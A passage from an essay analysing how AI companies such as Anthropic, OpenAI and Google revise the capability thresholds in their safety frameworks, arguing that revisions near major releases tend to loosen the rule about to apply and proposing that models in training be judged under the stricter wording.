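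Anthropic's extra biology filters on Fable 5 suggest that the company thought the danger began below its novel-weapons threshold. A high threshold does less harm if the company acts before a model reaches it, but outsiders cannot rely on a company to take precautions that no rule requires.

#### Redefined on approach

A model that crosses a threshold's old wording but not its new wording would be evidence that thresholds follow the models, especially if this happens repeatedly and always in the company's favor. The closest case is Mythos 5 and the novel-weapons threshold. OpenAI's treatment of Astra and Anthropic's declaration in November are counterexamples.

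Small revisions can also add up, as small increases in risk do when a company compares each model only with the last one. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, Astra would have needed a rating of Medium or lower with its safeguards on. Nobody has published such a rating, and it might mean little because the old method of testing models with safeguards on was flawed. Still, comparing each revision with the original version as well as the previous one would show how far a company has moved overall.

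### The reply that distant thresholds cannot be precise

Companies can answer that they write precise thresholds only for abilities that are close, because nobody understands the distant ones. Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. It said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

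Anthropic's experience with its self-replication and novel-weapons thresholds supports this reply, since the company came to think it had misjudged both. A precise threshold for an ability that no model has can easily measure the wrong thing, and may then commit a company to expensive safeguards for a harmless model.

But a distant threshold can be useful without being precise. OpenAI's description of a Critical cyber model lasted almost three years with only minor rewording, and it was clear enough for the company to apply to Astra. The EU code's requirement that companies define at least one tier above their current models also restores part of what Anthropic gave up.

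Uncertainty also cannot explain a consistent bias in the revisions. If companies revised their thresholds only because they were learning, they would sometimes find that a danger was greater than they thought and tighten the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all tightened some thresholds and loosened others, but in the revisions closest to major releases, the clearest loosening often concerned the rule that was about to matter.

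Companies could make threshold revisions easier to trust by promising to judge any model already in training under the old or new wording, whichever is stricter. They would not need to predict anything to do this. Anthropic already says it will try not to weaken its safety goals simply because it cannot achieve them, and this would be a firmer promise about thresholds. The drawback is that a faulty threshold would stay in force for one more release. Under this rule, Anthropic would probably have had to announce that Mythos 5 had crossed the old novel-weapons threshold and explain why it thought the wording was wrong.
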